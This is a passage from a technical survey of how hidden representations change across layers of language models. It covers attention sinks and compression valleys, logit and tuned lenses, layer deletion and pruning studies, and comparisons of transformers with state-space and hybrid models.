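The ablation also changes the hidden states of the ordinary tokens, because without sinks, heads that were nearly inactive start to mix information between tokens. The result therefore doesn't show how spread out the ordinary tokens were while the massive activation was present, though it does show that massive activations cause the valley in these models.

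### What happens to the ordinary tokens

A direct measurement would be to delete the first token's row from the matrix of hidden states, without changing the model, and recalculate the entropy at every layer. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues do not report this. The closest published test appears to be in Eliasof's *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026), which covers 14 decoder-only models from the Pythia, SmolLM, Qwen and Mistral families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks.

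Eliasof subtracts the average token state from each hidden state and calculates an effective rank at five depths. The lowest value fell at one of the three middle depths for 99.97% of model-prompt combinations. When Eliasof also scaled all the token states to the same length, the figure was still 91.3%, which suggests that the dip partly remains without differences in length. However, if the lowest value were equally likely to occur at any of the five depths, it would fall at one of the middle three 60% of the time.

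The order of the two steps causes a bigger problem. Subtracting the average before rescaling spreads the first token's direction into every other token. In the example with 99 spread-out tokens, the average has a component of length 10 along that direction, so subtracting it gives each ordinary token a shared component ten times as long as its own. Rescaling all the tokens to the same length afterwards gives an effective number of only 1.10, while rescaling them before subtracting the average would give 99. Eliasof's result therefore cannot show whether the ordinary tokens compress.

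In the same study, Eliasof also reworded the prompts, reordered the answer options and replaced some options with irrelevant ones. None of these changes moved the layer with the lowest effective rank in Pythia-2.8B, Qwen2.5-7B or Mistral-7B. This result fits a mechanism that depends little on the text.

Ordinary tokens also keep details that later layers use. Eliasof took pairs of prompts that differed in one answer option and copied only that option's hidden states from one prompt into the other, near the layer with the lowest rank. This made the replacement option the model's top answer in about one in ten examples. The two options' states must therefore still have differed at that depth in ways that affected the later layers.

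*The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the intrinsic dimension of the tokens within a prompt peaks in the early-to-middle layers. Such estimates rely on distances between close neighbours, so one remote token should affect them little. The peak is therefore evidence against a general collapse of the ordinary tokens, although their local dimension can rise while their overall spread narrows.

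Rizwan and colleagues showed that individual words are hardest to identify with linear probes in the middle layers, so the model may well make some details of ordinary tokens less prominent there. But the valley is not evidence of this, because the same curve would appear if every ordinary token kept all its detail.

### Mixing, compression and refinement

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues build a wider theory on their measurements, with three phases:

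- **Mixing, up to about 20% depth.** Heads spread their attention over many tokens, which brings context into each hidden state.
- **Compression, from about 20% to 85%.** The massive activation appears, entropy falls, and sinks stop most of the mixing. The model works on a compressed version of the text that keeps the high-level content.
- **Refinement, from about 85%.** The tokens' lengths become more equal, and many heads focus on the current token or the one before it as the model prepares its prediction.

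The phase boundaries differ between models. The mixing phase can be as short as one layer, as in Llama 3 8B, where the massive activation forms in the first of 32 layers. The final phase can also differ. Bloom 1.7B, the only one of the six models without rotary position embeddings (which encode position by rotating queries and keys), returns to broad mixing in this phase instead.

The attention measurements support the description of where heads attend. The ablation supports the claim that massive activations cause the low entropy in the second phase and, in Llama 3 8B, the sinks. The idea that the compressed states discard redundant content is an interpretation that the ablation does not test. The ablation also does not show that sinks exist to prevent too much mixing, because that would require evidence that the additional mixing harms the model.

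The recovery of entropy in the last phase is open to the same objection as the fall. The first token's hidden state goes from over 1,000 times the length of the others to less than 10 times, mainly because the others grow. By the theorem, this change removes the forced compression, so entropy can recover without any detail returning to the ordinary tokens.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also credit compression for the good performance of middle layers on embedding tasks, which peaked at 25–75% depth in their tests. They do not report embedding scores for the ablated models, so their evidence is only that compression and good embedding performance occur at similar depths. Even that match is loose, since Rizwan and colleagues found that their probing results dip at 40–60% depth, where entropy reaches its lowest point and starts to recover. They concluded that embedding quality does not peak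 where entropy is lowest.

### Models with fewer sinks or smaller activations

If massive activations existed only to create attention sinks, removing one should remove the other. Sun and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design or training at a time. They measured quality by perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss (lower is better).

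| Change to the model or its training | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation of each sub-layer's output | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Bounded function applied to each coordinate instead of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Input-dependent gate on each head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| Loss calculated only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

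The extra normalisation shrank the activations by a factor of seven but hardly affected the sinks. Training only on long contexts produced far larger activations and far fewer sinks. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby text, and that massive activations are a by-product of pre-norm, which lets large values build up in the residual stream. A model can do without either with no measurable increase in perplexity.

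The gate reduced both the sinks and the largest activation. It multiplies each head's output by a factor computed from the current hidden state, so it can switch a head off without a sink. A gate with fixed values did not have this effect, leaving sinks at 41.3% and the largest activation at 1,884. The effect of the input-dependent gate suggests that sinks serve the same function as a gate in models that lack one.

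An earlier gating study by Qiu and colleagues found a similar effect in a model with 15 billion parameters. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026), gating in that study reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. When all heads shared one gate, the activations shrank but the first token still received 30.1% of the attention. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin did not reproduce the benefit of gating in models with about a million parameters, where attention sinks and activation sizes also changed independently of each other.

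Other results also suggest that attention sinks can persist without massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes V-scale, a method that weakens the gradients reaching the value vectors. It suppresses massive activations, but the sinks persist. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 models without LayerNorm, the first token's hidden state no longer has an unusual length, but the models may still tend to attend to that token somewhat.

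Each attention head in OpenAI's gpt-oss models has a learned score that absorbs attention, so the head does not have to put all of its attention on tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found massive activations, low entropy and attention sinks in the 20-billion-parameter version. They suggest that the model still needs the first token as a bias, because the learned score has no value vector and so cannot add anything to the output.

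These experiments mostly tracked attention and activation size rather than entropy. If the theorem accounts for most of the valley, models with small activations should have a much shallower valley, or none. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) did measure entropy, but it compared a model with narrower middle layers to a constant-width baseline. Normalised entropy fell almost to zero in the baseline's middle layers, but not in the other model's. A language model can therefore work without a deep valley, though this comparison does not show how much the first token contributes to the valley.

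The valley curves for Pythia and Llama 3 come from models with ungated attention in every layer and a plain residual sum. Newer designs may not have the valley. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers and a recurrent alternative in the other 69. It also replaces the plain residual sum with Attention Residuals. According to Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, its developers report benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks.

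## What the late layers add

In many transformers, the entropy of the hidden states rises again near the output, mostly because the token vectors become more equal in length. This rise is not enough to determine what the last layers compute. To study that, researchers have decoded predictions from earlier layers and compared them with the model's final prediction. They have also deleted, swapped or skipped layers to see what the model can no longer do well.

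### The logit lens

A language model normally turns a hidden state into a prediction only once, after the last layer. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 for GPT-2, applies that last step early:

1. Run a text through the model and save the hidden state h after layer ℓ.
2. Apply the model's final LayerNorm to h.
3. Multiply the result by the output matrix W and apply softmax.

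LogitLens(h) = softmax(W · LayerNorm(h))

The final hidden state is h plus what the layers after ℓ add. The lens therefore gives the prediction the model would make if those layers added zero. In GPT-2, these early predictions get closer to the final one fairly steadily with depth.

Other models are harder to read this way. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports no sensible predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction was often the current token instead of a plausible next one.

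They also averaged the lens's predictions over many texts and compared the result with the average final prediction. Their measure was the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions p and q match:

D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q)

The divergence was about 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, but only 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B.

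### Changed coordinates and the tuned lens

If applying the output matrix to an early layer predicts the next token poorly, the model may not have computed that token yet, or the evidence for it may lie along directions that the output matrix does not use.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the output layer uses only the first. The score for "flooded" is that number, and the score for "closed" is its negative. (The example ignores normalisation.) After a middle layer, the state is (0, 3), where the 3 is strong evidence for "flooded". The logit lens still gives each word 50%, because the output layer doesn't use the second number. A later layer then copies this evidence into the first number, which makes the state (3, 3) and raises "flooded" to 99.8%.

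Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens adds a learned matrix A and a learned vector b for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

In the example, a matrix that maps (x, y) to (y, y) gives "flooded" a probability of 99.8% at the middle layer. Later layers may also add much the same vector whatever the text is. The logit lens leaves that vector out, and the vector b corrects for this.

To train the lens, Belrose and colleagues freeze the model, start with A as the identity matrix, and adjust A and b to bring the lens's prediction closer to the model's final one. This takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Because the target is the model's own output rather than the true next token, training doesn't reward the lens for learning things the model hasn't learned.

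In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout. A lens trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers with a modest rise in loss. The rise was larger between layers whose hidden states varied along different directions, which is consistent with coordinates changing gradually with depth.

The tuned lens is a trained probe, so its learned map A can do work that the model has not yet done, such as the copying step in the example. Belrose and colleagues therefore removed from the model's hidden states the directions that the lens relied on most. Removing these directions also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output.

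In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) decoded several open models and found mostly common tokens at the top of the early predictions. They call this pattern "Guess-then-Refine", in which the model starts with a statistical guess and later uses context to correct it. When a factual answer had several tokens, the first one needed more layers than the rest. "Guess" may be an overstatement, though, because a tuned lens that could decode nothing from a state would also favour common tokens, since doing so minimises its average loss.

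### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 models (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters) and four Pythia models (410 million to 6.9 billion). Without retraining, the altered models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, except after some changes to the first or last layers. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two layers was about as bad in some Pythia models but not in GPT-2.

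Swaps in the middle did less harm than deletions. The residual stream suggests why. If neighbouring layers add f and g, the normal order and the swapped order give

x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))

When each update changes the other layer's input only slightly, both results are close to x + f(x) + g(x). Deleting the first of the two layers removes f(x).

Lad and colleagues also studied Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi models of up to 3 billion parameters. They propose that decoder-only models work in four stages:

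| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Joins tokens into words and names | Early attention heads focus on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds features such as word sense | Probes for word sense peak near mid-depth, while logit-lens predictions are still uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint and peak at about 85% depth |
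| Residual sharpening | Rules out unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber the promoting ones in the last few layers |

Evidence for the third stage comes from probes trained on 32 such neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes on groups of neurons did better than probes on any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model itself. For the fourth stage, the test was to run a block of five layers twice. Repeating a block in the second half of the model made its predictions more confident, and repeating layers at around 80–90% depth also improved benchmark scores.

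Lad and colleagues note that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that several stages can overlap in one layer. A larger model, Gemma 3 12B, also provides evidence against the second stage, because Rizwan and colleagues' probes for word sense did worse at its intermediate depths.

### New results or a sharper prediction

A model could use its extra layers to build on earlier results or to make small corrections to a prediction it has mostly made. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested which of these happens, mainly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, with secondary checks on other Llama and Qwen models. Most of their measurements used ten school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

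The length of each layer's update relative to the residual stream dropped sharply around the middle layers and grew again only in the last few. The direction of the updates changed at the same point. Earlier updates tended to point against the existing hidden state, which suggests erasure, while later ones tended to reinforce it.

Next, they skipped one layer s at a time and measured how much the update of each later layer l changed:

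change = ‖u(l) − ū(l)‖ / ‖u(l)‖

Here u is a layer's normal update and ū is its update when an earlier layer is skipped. The measure is the largest change over all tokens and prompts, so that even a rarely used connection between layers shows up. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the layers above it, but the final prediction depended on these late layers about as much as on the earlier ones. The late layers thus seem to make corrections that all matter for the output but don't build much on one another.

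In a variant of the test, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for the tokens up to some position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model now had almost no effect, apart from a few layers near the top. The logit lens predictions began to converge on the model's final prediction at about the depth where this effect faded.

Part of this result follows from the design of a transformer. A layer's output for one token can reach later tokens only through attention in the layers above, so the last layer cannot affect them. But 40 layers lie above the midpoint of Llama 3.1 70B, so the design alone doesn't explain a sharp drop there. The test also used fixed text. During generation, a model picks a token from its final prediction and takes it as the next input, so late layers influence everything that follows.

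Models did not use more depth on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues calculated an average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens, for 20 problems at each difficulty level of the MATH dataset and 20 questions for each number of reasoning steps in MQuAKE. The average stayed about the same across difficulty levels and numbers of steps, though they could have missed a small shift with so few examples. They also trained models of about 244 million parameters from scratch on mathematics. These models used more layers for later steps of a calculation, so a transformer can learn to do this.

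Finally, they trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so they conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the error of a linear map depends mostly on the directions in which hidden states vary most. A new computation confined to a few directions with little variance would barely change the error.

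### How much a model can lose

Pruning studies remove many layers at once, usually to make a model cheaper to run. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, score each layer by how much it turns the hidden state:

BI = 1 − average cosine similarity between the layer's input and output

They then delete the lowest-scoring layers without retraining. With about a quarter of the parameters removed, the results depend heavily on the task. In this table, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, HellaSwag is a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, and XSum is a summary-writing task.

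| Model | Parameters removed | MMLU | HellaSwag | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.1% | 45.4 → 44.0 | 71.3 → 53.0 | 19.4 → 0.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 24.6% | 55.0 → 54.7 | 74.8 → 66.6 | 23.5 → 17.6 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 24.2% | 53.9 → 45.8 | 67.6 → 57.0 | 20.8 → 0.04 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 24.7% | 59.5 → 52.1 | 71.1 → 60.6 | 25.0 → 15.1 |

The pruned Llama 2 7B can no longer write a summary, although its MMLU score alone would suggest that it hardly needs the missing layers. Elsewhere, the paper reports an MMLU score of 52.2 for the pruned Llama 2 13B.

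Unlike other late layers, the last layer is not redundant. Deleting it from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only its attention raised perplexity to 7.65, while deleting only its feedforward network raised it to 12.35. Men and colleagues suggest that this feedforward network works as part of the output classifier.

When the same method removed 25% of Mamba-2.8B, the model's HellaSwag score fell from 61.8 to 52.4, but its XSum score fell only from 15.0 to 14.0. Its MMLU score was close to chance before pruning, so that benchmark couldn't show any damage.

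Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed a continuous block of layers. For each block size, they chose the block whose input and output vectors at the last token had the smallest angle between them. They then fine-tuned the model briefly on web text to repair the damage. As they removed more layers, MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat, then fell abruptly to chance. The fall came when they had removed 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2 models (up to 70 billion parameters), 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen models.

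After healing, the loss on next-token prediction rose slowly and steadily with every layer removed, even where MMLU collapsed. A multiple-choice score changes only when a different option becomes the most probable, so it can stay the same through a long decline in the probabilities.

Gromov and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, which removes the deepest layers except the last. This badly damaged Llama 2 70B, but after healing (fine-tuning the pruned model), the simpler rule did about as well as the rule based on angles. They infer that fine-tuning mainly repairs the mismatch where the two remaining parts of the model meet.

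### Why reasoning suffers first

In Llama 2 70B, GSM8K and HellaSwag scores fell as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers. They suggest that deep layers matter less for storing knowledge than for computations such as mathematical reasoning. They also considered that errors might build up when a model has to write many tokens before it answers. To distinguish between these explanations, they had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU, and accuracy stayed flat under moderate pruning. This test is not very sensitive, because writing out the reasoning had already lowered the unpruned model's accuracy from about 69% to 43%.

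Later studies found damage from removing far fewer layers. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that removing one or two layers can severely reduce the gains a model gets from reasoning for longer. Scores collapsed on long reasoning problems but stayed stable on knowledge tasks. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed one layer at a time and found sharp drops on GSM8K and on HumanEval+, a programming test. The layers responsible differed between Qwen and Mistral models. XSum scores stayed largely stable, so the collapse Men and colleagues saw in 7-billion-parameter models probably requires removing more than one layer.

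A small loss of accuracy at each step could cause a large loss over a long solution. If a solution has 100 steps and the model gets each right 99% of the time, it completes 37% of solutions without a mistake. At 97% per step, it completes 5%. A multiple-choice question may depend on only one such step, so accuracy would fall only from 99% to 97%. Real models can notice and correct mistakes, so their accuracy on full solutions depends less strictly on their accuracy per step.

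Removing early layers can hurt a model more than removing late ones. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers of Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on HellaSwag. Removing early layers lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points under one scoring method and up to 50 under another. Removing middle or late layers made almost no difference.

### What a redundant layer proves

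Deleting a layer removes only what that layer adds to the residual stream, and the rest passes through unchanged. If a model still works without the layer, the remaining layers can produce nearly the same output on that test, but the hidden states at that depth may still hold a lot of information.

The toy network from the first section makes this concrete. Its input is (a, b, 0), its first layer writes ab into the third slot, and its second layer adds 9ab. Suppose the second layer computes ab afresh from a and b, and the prediction is the sign of the third number. (The third layer plays no part here.)

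| Layers deleted | Final state | Prediction of ab |
|---|---|---|
| None | (a, b, 10ab) | Correct |
| First | (a, b, 9ab) | Correct |
| Second | (a, b, ab) | Correct |
| Both | (a, b, 0) | None |

The network can lose any one of these layers and still work, but it must keep at least one. Tests that delete one layer at a time therefore cannot show how many layers a model could lose together.

The last row also shows that a prediction can fail without any loss of information, since (a, b, 0) still determines ab. Similarly, when the first layer of GPT-2 is deleted, the token vectors still identify every word, but the model fails because its later layers receive inputs unlike any they were trained on.

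Similar hidden states don't reliably show that a layer is redundant either. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared several ways of choosing which layers to remove. One used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same set of inputs. Another swapped the weights of two layers and measured the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. In Qwen3-8B, removing the single layer chosen by CKA raised perplexity by 9.6%, while removing the one chosen by the swap test raised it by 2.5%. With three layers removed, the increases were 24.3% and 10.2%, respectively.

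Garcia's other test copied one layer's weights over another's, which removed the overwritten layer's computation. In Qwen3-8B, pruning by this test did several times more damage than pruning by the exchange test. In Llama 3.1 8B, pruning by either test was equally damaging. Two layers can thus be swapped in order even when neither can replace the other, and how much this matters depends on the model.

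### One question set, two readouts

Deletion tests what a model needs for its output, while probes test what a trained classifier can read from its layers. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared the model's own readout with linear probes on the same four multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

The first readout applied the logit lens at every layer and took the answer option with the highest score. In the larger models, accuracy stayed roughly flat until 40–60% depth, then rose sharply towards the end. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the final scores but did not change the shape of the curve. Perplexity on Wikipedia text followed a similar course, falling from over 10,000 in early layers to between 10 and 25 at the output.

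For the second, they trained linear probes on every layer of Pythia 410M and 6.9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 7B, using each benchmark's training questions. On the test questions, accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% depth and then declined. The output matrix could therefore often barely extract an answer from the layers where the probes did best.

Both results can be true because they measure how much information different decoders can use. The logit lens applies the same decoder at every layer, one trained with the model to read its final hidden state. The probe is trained separately for each layer on labelled answers. In the two-number example, a probe could read the answer from (0, 3) perfectly while the logit lens did no better than chance.

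A change of coordinates is probably not the whole explanation. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the first readout with tuned lenses for Pythia 410M, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, and the curves looked much the same. However, those lenses were trained to imitate next-token predictions on general text, while the probes were trained on the benchmark's own questions.

The two decoders may also use different information from the hidden state. Suppose the question is which object a magnet attracts, and the second option, a nail, is correct. A probe trained on option numbers depends on the state indicating "second", while the output layer depends on it favouring the word "nail". If late layers convert information about the option's number into information about its word, the model's answer improves but the probe's task gets harder, because the correct word changes with every question.

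The late decline in probe accuracy may partly reflect how the probes were fitted. Each probe had one pass through the training data at the same learning rate, but the norm of the hidden states can grow a lot with depth, so probes at different layers may not have come equally close to their best accuracy. The paper also doesn't specify how the token states were pooled. Neither the fitting nor the pooling affects the rise in the accuracy of the model's own answers, but that rise is less surprising than the probes' decline, because pretraining optimises the output layer to use only the final state.

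## Transformers, state-space models and hybrids compared

Most measurements so far come from transformers. The same probes and measures of spread work on the residual stream of a Mamba model, but a recurrent layer can carry much less information from earlier tokens to later ones than attention can.

### What one recurrent head can carry

Where an attention head keeps a key and a value for every earlier token, a head in Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, keeps only a matrix S with N rows and p columns, where p is the width of the head. At token t, it updates the matrix and then reads from it:

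S(t) = a(t) S(t−1) + Δ(t) b(t) x(t)ᵀ

y(t) = S(t)ᵀ c(t) + D x(t)

The vector x(t) holds p numbers of content. The vectors b(t) and c(t) hold N numbers each and determine where the head writes and where it reads. The number a(t) sets how much of the old matrix survives, Δ(t) sets the strength of the write, and D passes the current token straight through. Repeated substitution gives the weight with which an earlier token j reaches a later token t:

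T(t, j) = Δ(j) × (c(t) · b(j)) × a(j+1) × … × a(t)

Hoang and colleagues derive a limit from this formula in the October 2026 version of their study. For any cut in the text, the weights from tokens before the cut to tokens after it form a matrix with one row per later token. Each entry is the dot product of two vectors of N numbers, one that depends only on the later token's side of the cut and one that depends only on the earlier token's side. The matrix therefore has rank at most N.

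With N = 1, every later token receives the earlier tokens in the same proportions. In the one-number example from the first section, the state after "river" was 3.61, of which 0.01 came from "The" and 3.60 from "river". Later tokens can scale this mixture up or down, but they always get "The" and "river" in a ratio of 1 to 360, so none of them can read "The" alone.

Hoang and colleagues prove that an attention head with only two query and key coordinates can let any number of later tokens each read a different earlier token almost perfectly. They place the earlier tokens' keys at different points on a circle and make the queries long enough that softmax gives nearly all the weight to the matching key.

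The limit applies to a single head with its coefficients fixed, and is looser in practice than it sounds. In Mamba2Attn-2.7B, a hybrid with mostly Mamba-2 layers, N is 128 and each head is 64 wide, so a head can still carry up to 64 independent directions across the cut, the most its width allows. The 80 heads of a Mamba-2 layer together store 80 × 128 × 64 = 655,360 numbers. An attention layer with keys and values of 2,560 numbers each would store the same amount after 128 tokens and more with each further token, so the limit matters most when a model needs many separate items from a long text.

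The state size N does not limit the effective rank of a layer's hidden states, because the residual stream carries each token's own vector to the next layer regardless of what the recurrent state retains.

### How much spread survives to the output

Hoang and colleagues measured six transformers, nine SSMs and six hybrids, with 1.2 to 32 billion parameters, on seven kinds of text. Their SSM group includes RWKV-7 and DeltaNet, which use other recurrences of fixed size. For each input, they calculated the effective rank of all the token states at every layer and divided it by the largest possible value. They then compared the peak with the value at the output:

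| Family | Average peak rank | Share of the peak kept at the output | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 0.476 | 87.3% | 63.2–96.5% |
| SSMs | 0.493 | 55.2% | 30.1–93.1% |
| Hybrids | 0.495 | 56.1% | 15.2–82.9% |

The 87.3% for transformers is consistent with the compression valley because it compares only two points. Hidden states can collapse at mid-depth and still score close to 100% if the spread later recovers. The output state has also been through the final normalisation, which gives all token vectors similar lengths and stops a massive activation from dominating the rank.

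The SSM average hides two quite different groups. The four Mamba and Mamba-2 models kept 30–36% of their peak, while DeltaNet kept 93.1% and Gated DeltaNet 92.2%, both more than the average transformer. DeltaNet's update is

S(t) = S(t−1)(I − β k kᵀ) + β v kᵀ

which erases some of what the state holds under key k before it writes the new value v there. Whether this explains the high share is unknown, but low retention is clearly not a general property of recurrent models. Attention doesn't guarantee high retention either. Falcon-H1-1.5B runs attention and Mamba side by side in all 24 of its layers and kept only 15.2%, less than any model without attention.

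The share of their peak that the models kept also depended on the text. On lists of random identifiers, transformers kept 61.8%, SSMs 24.1% and hybrids 33.6%. On a set of documents followed by a question, they kept 94.2%, 67.0% and 66.1%.

To separate the effect of training from that of the design, Hoang and colleagues replaced the main weight matrices with random ones. The table gives the effective rank at the output for news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail:

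| Family | Trained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 0.502 | 0.267 |
| SSMs | 0.348 | 0.732 |
| Hybrids | 0.347 | 0.707 |

Training raises the final rank of the average transformer and lowers that of the average SSM. State size alone therefore cannot explain why trained Mamba models end up with low-rank hidden states, since the randomly initialized versions have the same state size and more than twice the rank. Transformers probably start with low rank because random attention weights average earlier tokens almost evenly, which makes the tokens' representations similar.

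The transformers always kept their trained token vectors, while the SSMs and hybrids lost theirs under two of the three randomisation schemes. Hoang and colleagues therefore treated Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B identically in a further test. Mamba had the higher final rank every time, but the gap was as much as 83% wider when both models had random token vectors instead of trained ones, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

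They also constructed a Mamba-2 layer that, when repeated, removes the difference between two tokens in many small steps until the effective rank approaches 1. Its recurrence is active throughout. The construction proves that a Mamba-2 network can lose diversity this way, but not that trained networks do.

### How steadily the states change

A hidden state can move a long way through the layers in a straight line or by constantly changing direction. Hoang and colleagues distinguish these cases using the ratio between local and global variation. Local variation is the distance between a layer's value and the midpoint of the values in the layers on either side, which is zero for a straight path. Global variation is the standard deviation of the values across all layers.

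On short news items from AG News, Pythia-1.4B had a local variation of 0.30 and a global variation of 1.05, a ratio of about 0.29. Mamba-1.4B had 0.11 and 0.71, a ratio of about 0.15. Mamba's path was steadier, partly because it has 48 layers, twice as many as Pythia. By a formula in the paper, a random walk would have a ratio of about 0.28 over 24 layers and 0.20 over 48, so Pythia's ratio is close to the random-walk value for its depth, while Mamba's is moderately below the value for its own.

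The contrast also depends on how one calculates it. On the lists of identifiers, Mamba2-1.3B's ratio was 58% of that of GPT-Neo-1.3B, a transformer, with one way of averaging and 82% with another. Subtracting the average token state before calculating the ratio reversed the models' order on one of these lists.

### Finding the position of the answer

Architecture may mainly affect what information about the rest of the text can be decoded from the last token. Hoang and colleagues tested this with location probes, linear classifiers that receive only the last token's hidden state and predict where the relevant item is in the prompt. One kind of prompt contains 35 key-value pairs of random identifiers and ends by asking for the value of one key. The probe predicts which of 11 possible positions the requested pair occupies. The other kind contains 13 documents, one of which answers the question,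 and the probe chooses among seven positions.

Chance accuracy is 9.1% on the first task and 14.3% on the second. When the researchers shuffled the labels as a control, no model's probe exceeded 9.9% on the first or 15.1% on the second.

In Pythia-2.8B, accuracy on the identifiers peaked at 99.7% and fell to 85.9% at the final layer. On the documents it peaked at 63.9% and fell to 45.1%. Averaging all token states instead of taking the last one lowered final-layer accuracy to 76.0% on the identifiers and 28.6% on the documents, presumably because only the tokens at the end can attend to the question.

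The most informative comparison is between Mamba2-2.7B and Mamba2Attn-2.7B, which has full attention in only 6 of its 64 layers:

| Measure | Mamba2-2.7B | Mamba2Attn-2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of peak rank kept, identifiers | 10.0% | 11.7% |
| Share of peak rank kept, documents | 50.2% | 42.8% |
| Location-probe accuracy | 55.1% | 90.8% |

The two models have similar effective rank but differ greatly in how well a linear probe can find the answer's position. Both results can hold because a linear probe for 11 positions depends on at most 10 directions in the hidden state, which has 2,560 dimensions in these models. A few attention layers can make the position readable along those directions while hardly changing the overall spread. Effective rank is also computed over every token in the text, whereas the probe uses only the last.

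Probe accuracy in hybrids sometimes jumps at the attention layers. In Zamba2-1.2B, among the layers up to the peak, those with attention raised accuracy on the identifiers by an average of 15.3 points, compared with 2.9 for purely recurrent layers. The largest single gains in Mamba2Attn and Qwen3.5-2B also came at attention layers, but the difference in average gain between attention and recurrent layers was not statistically significant in either model. RecurrentGemma-2B, however, made its largest gain, 57.8 points, at a recurrent layer.

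Within a single model, probes were not reliably more accurate at layers with higher rank. On the identifiers, rank and probe accuracy were positively correlated across layers in all six transformers, six of the nine SSMs and half of the hybrids. These correlations are rough because the team measured rank and probe accuracy on different inputs.

### What the revision changed

The study's first version, *A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, drew broader conclusions from five models and two retrieval tasks. It relied mainly on the cosine similarity between tokens in the same layer. This similarity was around 90% in GPT-Neo-2.7B and 70% in Pythia-2.8B through most of the network, then dropped to about 30% near the output in both. In Mamba-2.8B, it was about 10% until layer 40 of 64, then rose to 70%. Hoang and colleagues concluded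 that transformers make tokens alike early and more distinct late, while SSMs keep them distinct early and make them alike late.

Even then, Mamba2-2.7B did not fit well, because its similarity stayed fairly low throughout. The revision also shows that cosine similarity and effective rank do not always change together. In Mamba2-1.3B on AG News, effective rank fell from 0.423 at layer 19 to 0.170 at the output, while similarity fell only from 0.947 to 0.911.

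The first version also reported that as prompts grew from 300 to 2,000 tokens, the final-layer accuracy of location probes fell from 95.9% to 60.9% in Pythia-2.8B and from 93.0% to 41.7% in Mamba-2.8B. The paper attributed the decline to limited capacity, and the steeper fall in Mamba fits that explanation. But some decline was inevitable, because longer prompts contained more pairs and so gave the probe more positions to choose from. The revision holds the number of positions constant.

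The first version included a theorem that a Mamba layer changes its hidden states less than a transformer layer does. The theorem ignored normalisation and assumed random, independent token vectors. It did not hold as a general rule in the paper's own measurements, where Mamba2-2.7B's states varied about three times as much over depth as Pythia-2.8B's. The revision has different theorems, including the limit on what one head can carry.

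### Similar neighbours in differently shaped clouds

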